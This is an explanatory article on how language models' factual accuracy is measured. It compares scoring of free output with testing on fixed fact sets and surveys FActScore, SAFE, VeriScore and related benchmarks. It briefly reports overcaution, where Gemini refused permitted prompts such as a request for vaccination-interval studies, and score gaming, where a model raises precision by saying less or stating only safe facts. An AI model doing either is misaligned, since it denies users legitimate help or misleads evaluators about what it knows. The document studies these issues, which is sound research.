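# Measuring a language model's factual accuracy: the facts it tends to state and the facts it knows

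## What it means to score a model's outputs and what it means to test its knowledge

Large language models are the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model's factual accuracy, or factuality, is the extent to which its statements about the world are true. Evaluators measure it in two ways. In output-based evaluation, they let the model write freely, split the text into separate claims and calculate the share that is true. In fixed-set evaluation, they choose a set of facts before seeing any output and test the model on each one, however unlikely the model is to mention it. *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models* (Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues, 2023) drew this distinction and called the two approaches complementary. The paper introduced FACTOR, a benchmark (a standard test) from AI21 Labs.

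The two methods can give the same model very different scores, and they can rank two models in opposite orders. The explanation starts with how a model produces text.

### From probabilities to text

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example "So long and thanks for". With the vocabulary cut to four words for simplicity, the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write, a program picks one of these words, adds it to the text and runs the model again. If it picks "all", the model then gives "the" a probability of 0.77. The likelihood of a piece of text is the probability that the model assigns to it, given the text before it. For the continuation "all the", the likelihood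 is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34.

Question answering works the same way. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles" and then, after "Charles", to "Darwin". The answer comes from the model's parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can answer from its parameters alone, without search or supplied documents. Saying that a model "knows" a fact is shorthand for this ability.

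A program can pick the next word in several ways. One is sampling, which draws a word at random in proportion to the probabilities, so "all" comes up in about 44 runs out of 100. Lowering a setting called temperature makes likely words more likely, and raising it makes the probabilities more equal. In the textbook's example, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" to 0.59 and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95, while a temperature of 10 makes the four words almost equally likely. At low temperatures, a fact to which the model gives a modest probability may therefore never appear in the output.

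A model's probabilities come from training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers train the model to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The penalty at each step is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Over many examples, a model minimizes this penalty by matching its probabilities to how often each continuation occurs. Suppose 90 out of 100 short biographies of Einstein mention relativity and one mentions the refrigerator he helped design. A model that predicts such biographies well will write about relativity nearly every time and about the refrigerator hardly ever. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This also shifts the probabilities, so the facts a finished chatbot mentions depend only partly on how often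 they appeared in the pretraining text.

### Claims, exposure and the long tail

Counting true statements requires deciding what counts as one statement. A sentence is too big a unit. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences in biographies mixed supported and unsupported information. They therefore broke the text into short sentences that each convey one piece of information, which they called atomic facts. "Atomic claim" is a better name, since many of them turn out to be false. "She was born in Lima in 1950" contains two claims, one about the place and one about the year, and the model can get one right and the other wrong. A model's factual precision is the share of its claims that are true, or that a chosen source such as Wikipedia supports. *FactCorrector* (2026), a method for correcting long answers, still uses essentially the same definitions.

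Precision depends on which claims the model makes. The exposure of a fact is the share of the model's claims, under given prompts, that concern it. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, came close to measuring exposure directly. They asked 27 models about 155 topics, wording the request for each topic in 200 different ways. They split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million claims and grouped the claims that meant the same thing. For the four topics whose leading claims they show (democracy, free speech, the Berlin Wall and K-pop), the fifth most common claim appeared at most half as often as the most common one, and the most common claims gave broad, general information. In most of the model families, newer releases made more varied claims than older ones, and larger models made less varied claims than smaller ones. Comparing two models by their outputs may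 therefore test them on rather different facts.

*On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) finds the same concentration. When asked to write about a famous physicist, models most often chose Einstein, and across 100 samples they named only about 6% of the people on the corresponding Wikipedia list. In the wider experiment on professions, raising the temperature did little to widen the range of people named. Explicitly asking for other names produced more of them, so a model can know about a person or a fact that it almost never mentions without such a request.

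The long tail is the large number of facts that are each rarely written about or asked for, and models tend to be less accurate on them. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) took questions from trivia and search datasets and counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject of each question and its answer. BLOOM-176B, a large open model of the time, answered 25% of the trivia questions correctly when there were about ten such documents, and more than 55% when there were about ten thousand.

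Two further results count against the explanation that questions about rare facts are simply harder. People who had the relevant background text in front of them did best on the questions with the fewest documents, the opposite of the models' pattern. And when Kandpal and colleagues retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to certain questions, its accuracy fell sharply on the questions that had originally had many. The document counts are rough, since only about 60% of the documents the researchers checked by hand held relevant information. The models are also several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems. The retraining result is still good evidence of a causal link between relevant training documents and accuracy.

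When a fact appears more often in the training text, a model therefore tends to mention it more often and to be more likely to get it right. Most of the disagreement between the two kinds of score follows from this.

### The two scores as weighted averages

Take a list of N facts. For each fact f, let a(f) be the chance that the model is right about it, e(f) its exposure, and w(f) a weight that the evaluator chooses to reflect how much the fact matters. The exposures add up to 1, and so do the weights. Then:

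output-based score = Σ e(f) a(f)

fixed-set score = Σ w(f) a(f)

Scoring a model's outputs and testing its knowledge both average the same accuracies, and differ only in the weights. In an output score, the weights depend on how often the model states each kind of fact, while in a knowledge test the evaluator chooses them.

Evaluators also have some control over exposure, because they write the prompts. Min and colleagues chose the people whose biographies the models had to write, but not the facts each biography mentioned. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the subjects became rarer. An output-based score therefore always describes a model on a particular set of prompts. Min and colleagues compute precision for each response and then take the mean, so a short biography counts as much as a long one. To match their score, e(f) must be the average share of a response that concerns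 f, which can differ from f's share of all the claims pooled together.

Now let the evaluator treat all facts alike, so that w(f) = 1/N. The gap between the scores then has a simple form:

output-based score − fixed-set score = N × Cov(e, a)

Cov(e, a) is the covariance of exposure and accuracy across the list, which is positive when the two tend to be high together. It equals the mean of the products e(f)a(f) minus the mean of e times the mean of a. The mean of the products is the output-based score divided by N. The mean exposure is 1/N and the mean accuracy is the fixed-set score, so their product is the fixed-set score divided by N. Multiplying the difference by N shows that N · Cov(e, a) equals the output-based score minus the fixed-set score. A model that writes mostly about the facts on which it is most accurate will therefore score higher on its own output than on the list.

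Survey statisticians have long known this algebra. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the error of a sample average equals the covariance, across the whole population, between whether someone is in the sample and the value being measured, divided by the fraction of the population in the sample. The identity is exact however the sample was chosen. It therefore also applies to free text, where the model selects which facts to state.

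Meng's main warning, that collecting more data does not remove selection bias, also applies here. In his analysis of polling before the 2016 US presidential election, a correlation of only about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and reporting it made about 2.3 million responses no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 people. Similarly, an evaluator who checks a million freely written claims gets a very precise estimate of the output-based score, but that estimate may still be far from the fixed-set score.

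Following Meng's approach, one can split the gap into three factors:

gap = correlation of e and a × (standard deviation of e ÷ mean of e) × standard deviation of a

The gap is zero if a model mentions every fact equally often or is equally accurate on all of them. It is also zero if exposure and accuracy are unrelated. The gap could be negative, for instance if a model often writes about a subject on which its training text contains many popular errors. Given the evidence on frequency, though, we should expect a positive gap.

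### A worked example

Suppose a domain has 10 common facts and 90 rare ones, and two models have the accuracies and habits below. The numbers are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 10 common facts | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy on the 90 rare facts | 20% | 60% |
| Share of claims about common facts | 90% | 50% |
| Share of claims about rare facts | 10% | 50% |
| Output-based score | 87.5% | 77.5% |
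| Fixed-set score, equal weights | 27.5% | 63.5% |

For model A, the output-based score is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.875, and the fixed-set score is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.20 = 0.275. For model B, the output-based score is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.775, and the fixed-set score is 0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.635. Model A therefore scores 10 points higher than model B on its own output but 36 points lower on the fixed set.

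The identity accounts for both gaps. The covariance of exposure and accuracy is 0.006 for model A and 0.0014 for model B. Multiplying by 100 facts gives gaps of 60 and 14 percentage points. Within each model, exposure and accuracy each take only two values and rise together, so their correlation is exactly 1. Model A has the larger gap because its exposure and accuracy both vary more across facts.

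Model B is at least as accurate as model A on every fact. It gets the lower output-based score only because half of its claims are about difficult facts. If it kept its accuracy but made model A's mix of easy and difficult claims, it would score 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they compare disease rates in a young population and an old one. They usually solve it by applying each population's rates to a common age structure.

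The fixed-set score depends on how many rare facts the evaluator chooses to include. Adding another 900 rare facts lowers model A's score from 27.5% to about 21%, even though its accuracy on common facts and on rare facts stays the same. Its output-based score stays at 87.5% as long as a tenth of its claims still concern rare facts. A list can also miss whole areas that the evaluator never considered, a problem called availability bias.

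Which model is better depends on what someone wants to know. The output-based score shows how often a claim in a model's typical output will mislead readers. With model A, one claim in eight is false, and with model B more than one in five. A company that plans to publish short introductions to well-known subjects should care about that figure, provided that its prompts resemble those in the test. The fixed-set score estimates how likely a model is to be right when someone needs a fact from anywhere in the domain. A specialist who mostly looks up obscure matters would be badly served by model A, which is wrong about four rare facts in five despite its output-based score of 87.5%. To fit the fixed-set score more closely to a particular use, testers can give more weight to the facts that users need most often or to those where a mistake would do the most harm.

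Neither score measures how much a single answer says. A biography with only three safe statements can have perfect precision but be of little use. Coverage measures this as the share of facts on a reference list that the answer states. Many papers call it recall, but in testing knowledge, recall can also mean producing a stored fact when asked for it. Abstention, which means declining to answer or leaving a claim out, also affects these scores. Min and colleagues exclude refusals from their score and point out that a model can raise its precision by abstaining too often or by writing fewer facts.

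### What the formula leaves out

The sums run over the facts on a list, and a model's text also contains claims that match nothing there. A wrong birth year is an error about a real fact, so it lowers a(f) for that fact. A sister who never existed is different, because no entry on the list corresponds to her. Other unmatched claims are true and simply missing from the list. If a share u of all claims is unmatched, and a share t of those is true, the precision of the whole text becomes:

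(1 − u) × Σ e(f) a(f) + u × t

Here e(f) is the share among matched claims only. The correction can be large. If 15% of model A's claims were pure inventions, its precision would drop from 87.5% to about 74%, below that of a model B that invented nothing. Model A's score on a fixed-set test would stay the same.

There are theoretical reasons to expect false claims about rarely mentioned facts in particular. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) consider arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which can't be worked out from the rest of the training data. They prove that if such facts tend to appear only once in training, a pretrained model whose probabilities are well calibrated (roughly, they match real frequencies) must state falsehoods about them at a certain rate. They find no such statistical necessity for facts that tend to appear more than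 once, and they say later training may reduce the errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) adds that most mainstream evaluations reward hallucination when they should reward expressions of uncertainty.

The formula also assumes that a(f) is the same whether an evaluator asks for the fact or the model volunteers it. There is no guarantee of that. A model might answer a direct question correctly and get the same fact wrong halfway through an essay, an inconsistency that *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) sets out to measure. It could go the other way too, if a model tends to volunteer a fact only in contexts where it is likely to state it correctly. Allowing for two accuracies, one for volunteered facts and one for requested facts, adds a term to the gap:

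gap = N × Cov(e, a_requested) + Σ e(f) × (a_volunteered(f) − a_requested(f))

The covariance still captures the effect of which facts the model writes about. The added term captures the effect of how each fact comes up. An evaluator can't separate these effects by comparing the two overall scores, and would have to check the same facts both in the model's outputs and in a knowledge test.

Even then, a wrong answer to a direct question has two possible explanations. The fact may be missing from the model's parameters, which is a failure of encoding. A fact counts as encoded if it is stored there, however hard it is to retrieve. Or the fact may be stored but not retrieved by the question, which is a failure of recall. a(f) is the same in both cases.

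## Checking the facts in text the model writes freely

To score a model's own writing, an evaluator chooses prompts, collects answers, splits them into atomic claims, drops claims that nobody could check, compares the rest with a source and combines the results. Every step involves some judgment, so two evaluators who make different but reasonable choices can report scores tens of points apart for the same answers.

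### One short biography, step by step

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how accurately a model writes about botanists. She chooses three names and sends the model the words "Tell me about" followed by each name. One of the three is Ada Lindqvist, a fictional botanist. The model writes:

> Ada Lindqvist was a Swedish botanist, born in Uppsala in 1902. She studied at Lund and discovered three species of moss in Iceland. Her life is an inspiration to anyone who loves nature. She won the Norrby Medal and died in Stockholm in 1978.

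The evaluator splits this into 11 claims. In practice, the evaluator is usually a second language model. One claim, that Lindqvist's life is an inspiration, is an opinion, so the evaluator drops it and compares the other ten with an encyclopedia page about Lindqvist, which is also fictional.

| Claim | Encyclopedia page | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Lindqvist was Swedish | Agrees | Supported |
| She was a botanist | Agrees | Supported |
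| She was born in Uppsala | Agrees | Supported |
| She was born in 1902 | Has 1904 | Unsupported |
| She studied at Lund | Agrees | Supported |
| She discovered three species of moss | Agrees | Supported |
| She discovered them in Iceland | Has Norway | Unsupported |
| She won the Norrby Medal | No mention | Unsupported |
| She died in Stockholm | Agrees | Supported |
| She died in 1978 | Agrees | Supported |

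Seven of the ten claims are supported, so the answer's factual precision is 70%. The medal counts against the model even though Lindqvist may well have won it. If the evaluator had searched the web and found an obituary that mentions the medal, precision would be 80%. If the evaluator had kept the opinion and counted it as unsupported, precision would be 7/11, or 64%.

Her overall score depends on how she combines this answer with the other two. Suppose the model makes only three claims about the second botanist, all supported, and declines to write about the third. The mean precision of the two answers is 85%. Pooling their claims gives 10 out of 13, or 77%. Counting the refusal as a zero lowers the mean to 57%.

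### How the method developed

Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, introduced a test set called FactualityPrompts. They gave pretrained models a true or false sentence, let them continue the text, and compared the continuation with Wikipedia without splitting it into claims. They measured the share of named entities (people, places, dates and so on) in the continuation that did not appear on the relevant Wikipedia page, and the share of continuations that a separate model judged to follow from Wikipedia sentences. The entity measure had a correlation of −0.77 with the judgments of one of the researchers, who had carefully checked 200 continuations. The correlation weakened to −0.46 when they used a majority vote between that researcher and two crowd workers. The entity measure also misses false sentences whose named entities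 all appear on the page.

FActScore (Min et al., 2023) checks a text one claim at a time. Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people who have Wikipedia pages. Annotators corrected a machine-made list of the claims in each biography, and other annotators labelled each claim as supported, unsupported or irrelevant. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, 71.5%. Scores are now much higher, according to *Factuality*, a set of university lecture slides (O'Connor, 2025).

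Checking a biography by hand cost about $4, so Min and colleagues also built an automatic checker. It retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true or false. They used it on 6,500 biographies, which would have cost $26,000 to check by hand.

In 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues extended the approach beyond biographies with LongFact, a set of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, written by GPT-4. Their checker, SAFE, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, removes claims that are irrelevant to the prompt, runs several Google searches and then gives a verdict. They also introduced a score, F1@K, that rewards a model for saying more. If an answer has C claims, of which S are supported, then:

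precision P = S / C

recall R = the smaller of S / K and 1

F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S = 0

K is the number of supported claims needed for full recall. With K set to 14, the Lindqvist biography has a precision of 0.7 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1@K is 0.58. The three-claim biography has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.21, so it scores 0.35. The refusal scores 0. F1@K therefore ranks the longer biography above the shorter one, even though three of the longer one's claims are unsupported. Recall here counts supported claims, however trivial, so it does not measure coverage.

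Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, found that SAFE's claim lists included opinions and trivia such as "3.2 is a number". SAFE also split some sentences into overlapping claims, so that an error or success in one sentence counted several times. It extracted four claims from one sentence about Longwood House: that the house is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims about events or states, and it uses neighbouring sentences to work out what words like "she" refer to. In a blind comparison, annotators preferred SAFE's lists in only 26 of 360 judgments.

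VeriScore uses F1@K and sets K to the median number of claims across all the models compared. A model's score can therefore change when the evaluator adds a model that makes more claims. Song and colleagues attribute a large gap between two versions of GPT-3.5 to answer length. The earlier version averaged 56.0 with about 16 sentences per answer, and the later one averaged 43.5 with about 9.

Researchers still use roughly this method. *VeriFastScore* (2025) builds on VeriScore to create a faster metric. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 running the pipeline.

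### Error rates on real users' prompts

Developers can test models on prompts closer to what their users ask. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI published a chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, which gives three figures for each model. The table lists each new model after the one OpenAI describes as its predecessor.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Answers with at least one major incorrect claim | Correct claims per answer |
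|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |

The last column helps to interpret the first. If the error rates pool all claims, o3 made about 1.1 incorrect claims per answer and gpt-5-thinking about 0.3, a large gain in accuracy for a loss of only half a correct claim. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main made about 0.4 fewer incorrect claims per answer but also 0.9 fewer correct ones, so some of its improvement may come from saying less.

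The models could browse the web in this test, so the figures describe a product with search and say little about parametric knowledge.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) reports factual error rates on three sets of prompts: fact-heavy conversations from ChatGPT, conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access measures the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. Compared with GPT-5.5 Instant, the updated GPT-5.6 Sol cuts error rates by roughly 60% on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cuts them by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI warns that it chose these prompts to be difficult and that the error rates do not show how often ChatGPT is wrong in ordinary use.

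### Choices that move the score

Evaluators who build prompts from a list of entities can control how difficult the prompts are. Min and colleagues deliberately chose people who varied widely in fame, but real users may ask mostly about well-known people or may not ask for biographies at all. *FactBench* (Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead drew its prompts from a million logged conversations between people and chatbots. The most common subjects in its final set of 1,000 prompts are travel itineraries, medical questions and recipes.

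But FactBench also overstates how often models go wrong in ordinary use, because its creators kept the prompts that had drawn the most unsupported or undecidable claims from earlier models. Measured with their own checker, GPT-4o's precision was 76% on the hard prompts and 92% on the easy ones.

The type of task can also change which model scores higher. In VeriScore's results, the open model Mixtral-8x22B scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on questions from a Reddit forum for simple explanations (64.9 to 63.4) but lower on biographies (47.6 to 52.7).

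**Decoding settings.** Lee and colleagues compared greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, with sampling from the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Their largest model, with 530 billion parameters, had an entity error rate of 33.3% with sampling and 20.9% with greedy decoding. A model with 8.3 billion parameters had a rate of 28.1% with greedy decoding, which was lower than the largest model's rate with sampling.

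Greedy text was also far more repetitive, so an evaluator who does not remove duplicates will count the same fact repeatedly. The researchers compromised by making sampling less random as each sentence goes on, because the later words usually decide whether the sentence is true. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, one version of this method reduced entity errors from 52.4% to 42.1% and kept the text much more varied than greedy decoding did. These were pretrained models from 2022, and the effect may be smaller in current chatbots. Even so, a score is hard to interpret unless the evaluator reports the decoding settings.

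**Abstention.** ChatGPT's score of 58.3% on FActScore leaves out the 14.2% of prompts on which it declined to write a biography. Counting those as zeros would lower its score to 50.0%. InstructGPT rarely declined, so its score would fall only from 42.5% to 42.3%, and ChatGPT's lead would shrink from about 16 points to about 8.

Neither rule is right for every purpose. A refusal is better than a made-up biography, but some refusals are unhelpful. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused almost 10% of FactBench's hard prompts, and Fatahi Bayat and colleagues judged its reason invalid in a quarter of the refusals they inspected. In one, it treated a request for studies on the interval between COVID vaccinations as a request for medical advice. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the abstention rate and the average number of claims alongside precision, which lets readers apply their own rule.

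**The knowledge source.** FActScore compares a biography with the subject's own Wikipedia page, so it can miss support for a true claim that appears on another page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty. The biography correctly named the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but that fact is on the film's page and not on Flaherty's.

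Web search covers more, but it often doesn't show whether a claim is true. When Song and colleagues had people check 320 claims against Google results, the results supported 55% of the claims, contradicted fewer than 3%, and were inconclusive for the remaining 42%. So "unsupported" often means that nobody found the evidence, and calling every unsupported claim a hallucination will exaggerate a model's errors.

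Automatic checkers also make mistakes. Zhao and colleagues had three people with full internet access label 786 claims from biographies. FActScore's automatic checker agreed with the majority label on 70% of the claims, SAFE on 84%, and the team's own method, BAFE, on 89%. BAFE checks Wikipedia first and searches the web only for claims that Wikipedia does not support.

The choice of checker can matter more than the choice of model. On FactBench's hard prompts, GPT-4o's precision was 57% with FActScore, 67% with SAFE, 76% with the researchers' own checker and 87% with Factcheck-GPT. The order of the models changed too, with Llama 3.1 70B marginally ahead of GPT-4o under FActScore but more than five points behind under the researchers' checker.

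In *OpenFActScore*, Lage and Ostermann (2025) rebuilt FActScore with open models. GPT-4's biographies scored 73.1 and 59.9 under the two original automatic checkers and 50.1 under the open one. Yet across ten models, the open checker's scores had a correlation of over 0.99 with those of each original checker. The models differed widely in quality, which makes them easy to rank, but the top two, GPT-4 and ChatGPT, still changed places under one of the checkers.

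A little algebra explains why levels can shift so much while rankings mostly hold. Let p be the true precision, s the share of true claims that the checker accepts, and f the share of false claims that it wrongly accepts. Then:

measured precision = p × s + (1 − p) × f

Suppose s is 0.95 and f is 0.20. A model with a true precision of 58% will appear to have 63.5%, and one with 95% will appear to have 91.25%. The measured gap between two models is the true gap multiplied by s − f, here 0.75, so their order stays the same as long as s and f are the same for both. But s and f may differ between models. For example, if one model's claims are more obscure, the checker will probably fail to find evidence for more of its true claims.

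With the same figures, the checker's mistakes make up a larger share of the rejected claims as models improve. For every 100 claims by the model with 95% precision, the checker rejects 4.75 true ones and 4 false ones, so more than half of the claims it counts as errors are true. An evaluator can correct for this by labeling a sample of claims by hand to estimate s and f, then calculating the true precision, p = (measured precision − f) / (s − f). Without this correction, a measured error rate of a few percent may reflect the checker's mistakes as much as the model's.

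### Why longer answers are less accurate

Min and colleagues found that claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than claims near the start. They suggested that this happens because early mistakes lead to later ones and because models tend to state the most widely known facts first. Zhao and colleagues tested both explanations and a third, that models lose accuracy simply because they have more preceding text to take into account.

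GPT-4o wrote five biographies of each of 183 people, from prompts that differed only in the number of words requested. Precision, the share of claims that are supported, fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, precision fell from 98.1% to 96.9%. If the number of claims grows in proportion to the words, a 500-word biography contains nearly five times as many supported claims as a 100-word one and almost nine times as many unsupported ones.

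To test whether errors spread, the researchers first checked whether one unsupported claim makes another more likely. It did, but only for the next claim, with a correlation of about 0.1. They then changed facts in the first sentence of each biography, such as Harrison Ford's date of birth, and had GPT-4o continue from there. Precision dropped by 14 points in the first sentence but by only half a point in the second, and the rest of the text was, if anything, slightly more accurate than usual (91.2% against 90.8%).

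To test the effect of preceding text, they asked for a 200-word section on each person's career after a section on another part of the person's life. Making the first section longer hardly changed the accuracy of the second. As a first section on early life grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section fell from 92.5% to 92.3%.

That left the possibility that the model runs out of facts it knows well. In one condition, GPT-4o wrote separate 400-word answers on two subjects, such as a person's early life and career. In the other, it wrote 200 words on each subject in a single answer, then did the same in a second answer with the order reversed. Both conditions produced 400 words per subject, but in the second the model never had to write more than 200 words on a subject in one answer. Precision was 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points higher in the second condition for every pair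 of subjects. For early life and personal life, it was 85.4%, compared with 82.5% in the first condition.

The experiment is good evidence that running out of well-known facts is the main cause of the decline, at least for GPT-4o, the only model tested. However, part of the decline may come from the checker, because evidence for true but obscure details is harder to find. One of the paper's examples also fits the explanation badly, because the longer answer got wrong a fact that the shorter one also included. A 200-word biography of the Indian judge Nisar Ahmad Kakru wrongly dated his appointment as a chief justice to 2009, while the 100-word version gave a start date of February 2010.

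If the explanation is right, the usual length of a model's answers is one of the habits that determine each fact's exposure. Short answers mostly contain the facts about which the model is most accurate, and more obscure facts appear as answers get longer.

### Raising precision by saying less

A model can raise its precision without knowing anything more. One way is to write less, since an extra claim lowers an answer's expected precision whenever its chance of being true is below the answer's current precision. If 95% of the claims so far are true, adding a detail that is 85% likely to be right lowers the expected score, even though most readers would want that detail. The biography of Lindqvist would have scored 100% if it had stopped after saying that she was a Swedish botanist from Uppsala. A model can also keep the answer the same length but choose safer facts, or replace a precise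 date with "in the early twentieth century".

Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, tried to let users control this trade-off. The user asks for, say, 90% factuality, and the model should write as much as it can while meeting that target. To create training examples, the researchers had Mistral-7B, a small open model, write a biography. They split the biography into claims, asked the model whether each was true, and used the probability it gave to "True" as its confidence. They then removed the least confident claims one at a time until the rest met the target, had GPT-4 turn the remaining claims back into prose, and trained Mistral-7B on the results.

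| Share of answers that met the target | 80% target | 90% target | 100% target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction about factuality | 15.9% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Instruction only | 14.8% | 3.8% | 0% |
| Instruction after training | 18.7% | 12.6% | 23.6% |

Training helped, while telling the untrained model to be more certain did not, but most of the trained model's answers still missed every target. The trained model met the 100% target more often than the 90% one, even though an answer with no errors satisfies both. This is probably because the stricter instruction leads it to write much less.

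Gong and colleagues also report that the trained model gives more information at the same level of factuality, though they describe the gap as small. That result depends on how information is defined, and the paper gives two definitions. The introduction counts supported claims relative to the length of the answer, while the metrics section counts all claims, true or false. Under the second definition, a model can score as more informative by inventing claims. A count of supported claims per answer, like the one in OpenAI's chart, avoids this problem and is easy to publish alongside precision.

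### Two models, two sets of facts

Even with the same prompts, settings and checker, two models' scores are based on different facts. Min and colleagues found that Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two small models from 2023, both had a precision of around 40%. But Alpaca's biographies contained about 17 claims on average and Vicuna's about 46, so Alpaca made roughly 7 supported claims per person and Vicuna 18. We can't tell from these scores whether Vicuna knew more or Alpaca knew just as much and wrote less of it.

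Comparing two models only on prompts that both answer removes the effect of refusals, but the answers will still contain different claims. Steering the models towards a particular fact does not fully solve this. Muhlgay and colleagues gave two models the beginning of a Wikipedia passage, cut off just before a known fact, and let them continue freely. Their annotators needed a "neutral" label as well as "true" and "false", because a continuation might not mention the fact.

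The main argument for output-based evaluation is that people read what models write. Whether a model has an obscure date right or wrong doesn't affect readers unless it states the date. Checking free text also catches claims the model has made up entirely, which a test on a fixed set of facts misses. Min and colleagues add that short-answer tests miss mistakes that appear late in long answers.

This argument is strong when the prompts, answer length and access to search match how people use the model. It is much weaker when the test asks for biographies but people mostly use the system for recipes and medical questions.

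## Asking about a set of facts chosen in advance

In fixed-set evaluation, the evaluator asks every model about the same facts. The score then depends on which facts the evaluator chose rather than on which facts each model tends to state. It also depends on how the evaluator counts refusals to answer.

### From a list of facts to a score

Suppose the evaluator who checked the biography of Ada Lindqvist now wants to know how much the model knows about botanists in general. Nobody can list every fact about botanists, so she first defines the population of facts as the birthplace, birth year, university and year of death of each of the 5,000 botanists in an encyclopedia, which makes 20,000 facts. Her score will describe only those facts, so it won't show whether the model knows which plants these botanists discovered.

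Next she draws a random sample of the facts. If she picks 1,000, the 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the model's accuracy and n is the number of questions. For an accuracy of 55%, the margin is 3.1 percentage points either way. Most of the 5,000 botanists are obscure, so a simple random sample will include few famous ones. To compare the two groups, she can sort the botanists into popularity bands, for instance by page views, and draw the same number of facts from each band.

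Each question needs a single answer that will stay correct. "Where did Ada Lindqvist work?" may have several answers, so it is better to ask "In what year was the Swedish botanist Ada Lindqvist born?" *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis in which a program writes and revises the questions. One draft question asked which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law. Many cases have, so the program revised the question to specify a Privy Council case from 2020. The program also rejected a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last changed, because knowing the answer has little to do with knowing Python.

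The evaluator then verifies the answers, since an encyclopedia can be wrong. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had three people check every question and answer in FACTS Parametric, the part of Google's factuality tests that covers parametric knowledge. The checkers could use the whole web, but a question was removed if they couldn't also find a Wikipedia page that confirmed its answer.

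Some answer formats reward guessing. With four options per question, a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 55%. Most current tests therefore ask for a short answer in the model's own words. The evaluator then also has to decide how exact an answer must be. For example, *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) accepts any longitude for Lilongwe between 33.7586 and 33.8022. The evaluator should also switch off web search and decide whether to say in the prompt that the model can decline to answer when it is unsure.

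A second language model usually grades the answers. In AA-Omniscience, for example, the reference answer to a question about the heating value of coal coke is 24.8 million Btu per short ton. The grader should mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect. It should mark as "not attempted" any answer that only recommends checking a table.

Haas and colleagues looked for answers that were hard to grade by running an automatic grader ten times on each answer, at a high temperature, and reading the answers whose grades differed most. In one, a model stated that the astronomer Annie Jump Cannon could classify three stars a minute, or 180 an hour, when the reference answer was 200.

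Finally, the evaluator reports accuracy separately for each popularity band. A single average would hide the difference between famous and obscure subjects, and readers who care about a different mix of subjects need the separate figures to compute their own average.

### From missing words to popularity bands

Petroni and colleagues introduced LAMA, the first widely used test of this kind, in 2019, when language models mostly completed text and could not reliably answer questions. They turned entries from existing databases and question sets into sentences with a word missing, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether the model's most likely word was correct. LAMA contains about 50,000 facts, according to Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge*.

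The results depend on how the sentence is worded. In 2020, Jiang and colleagues raised accuracy on LAMA from 31.1% to 39.6% by searching for better wordings of its sentences. They did not change the model's parameters, so the original wordings had failed to elicit some facts that other wordings did. A score from a single wording is therefore best read as a lower bound on what the model knows, though only a rough one, because some wordings also make a lucky guess more likely.

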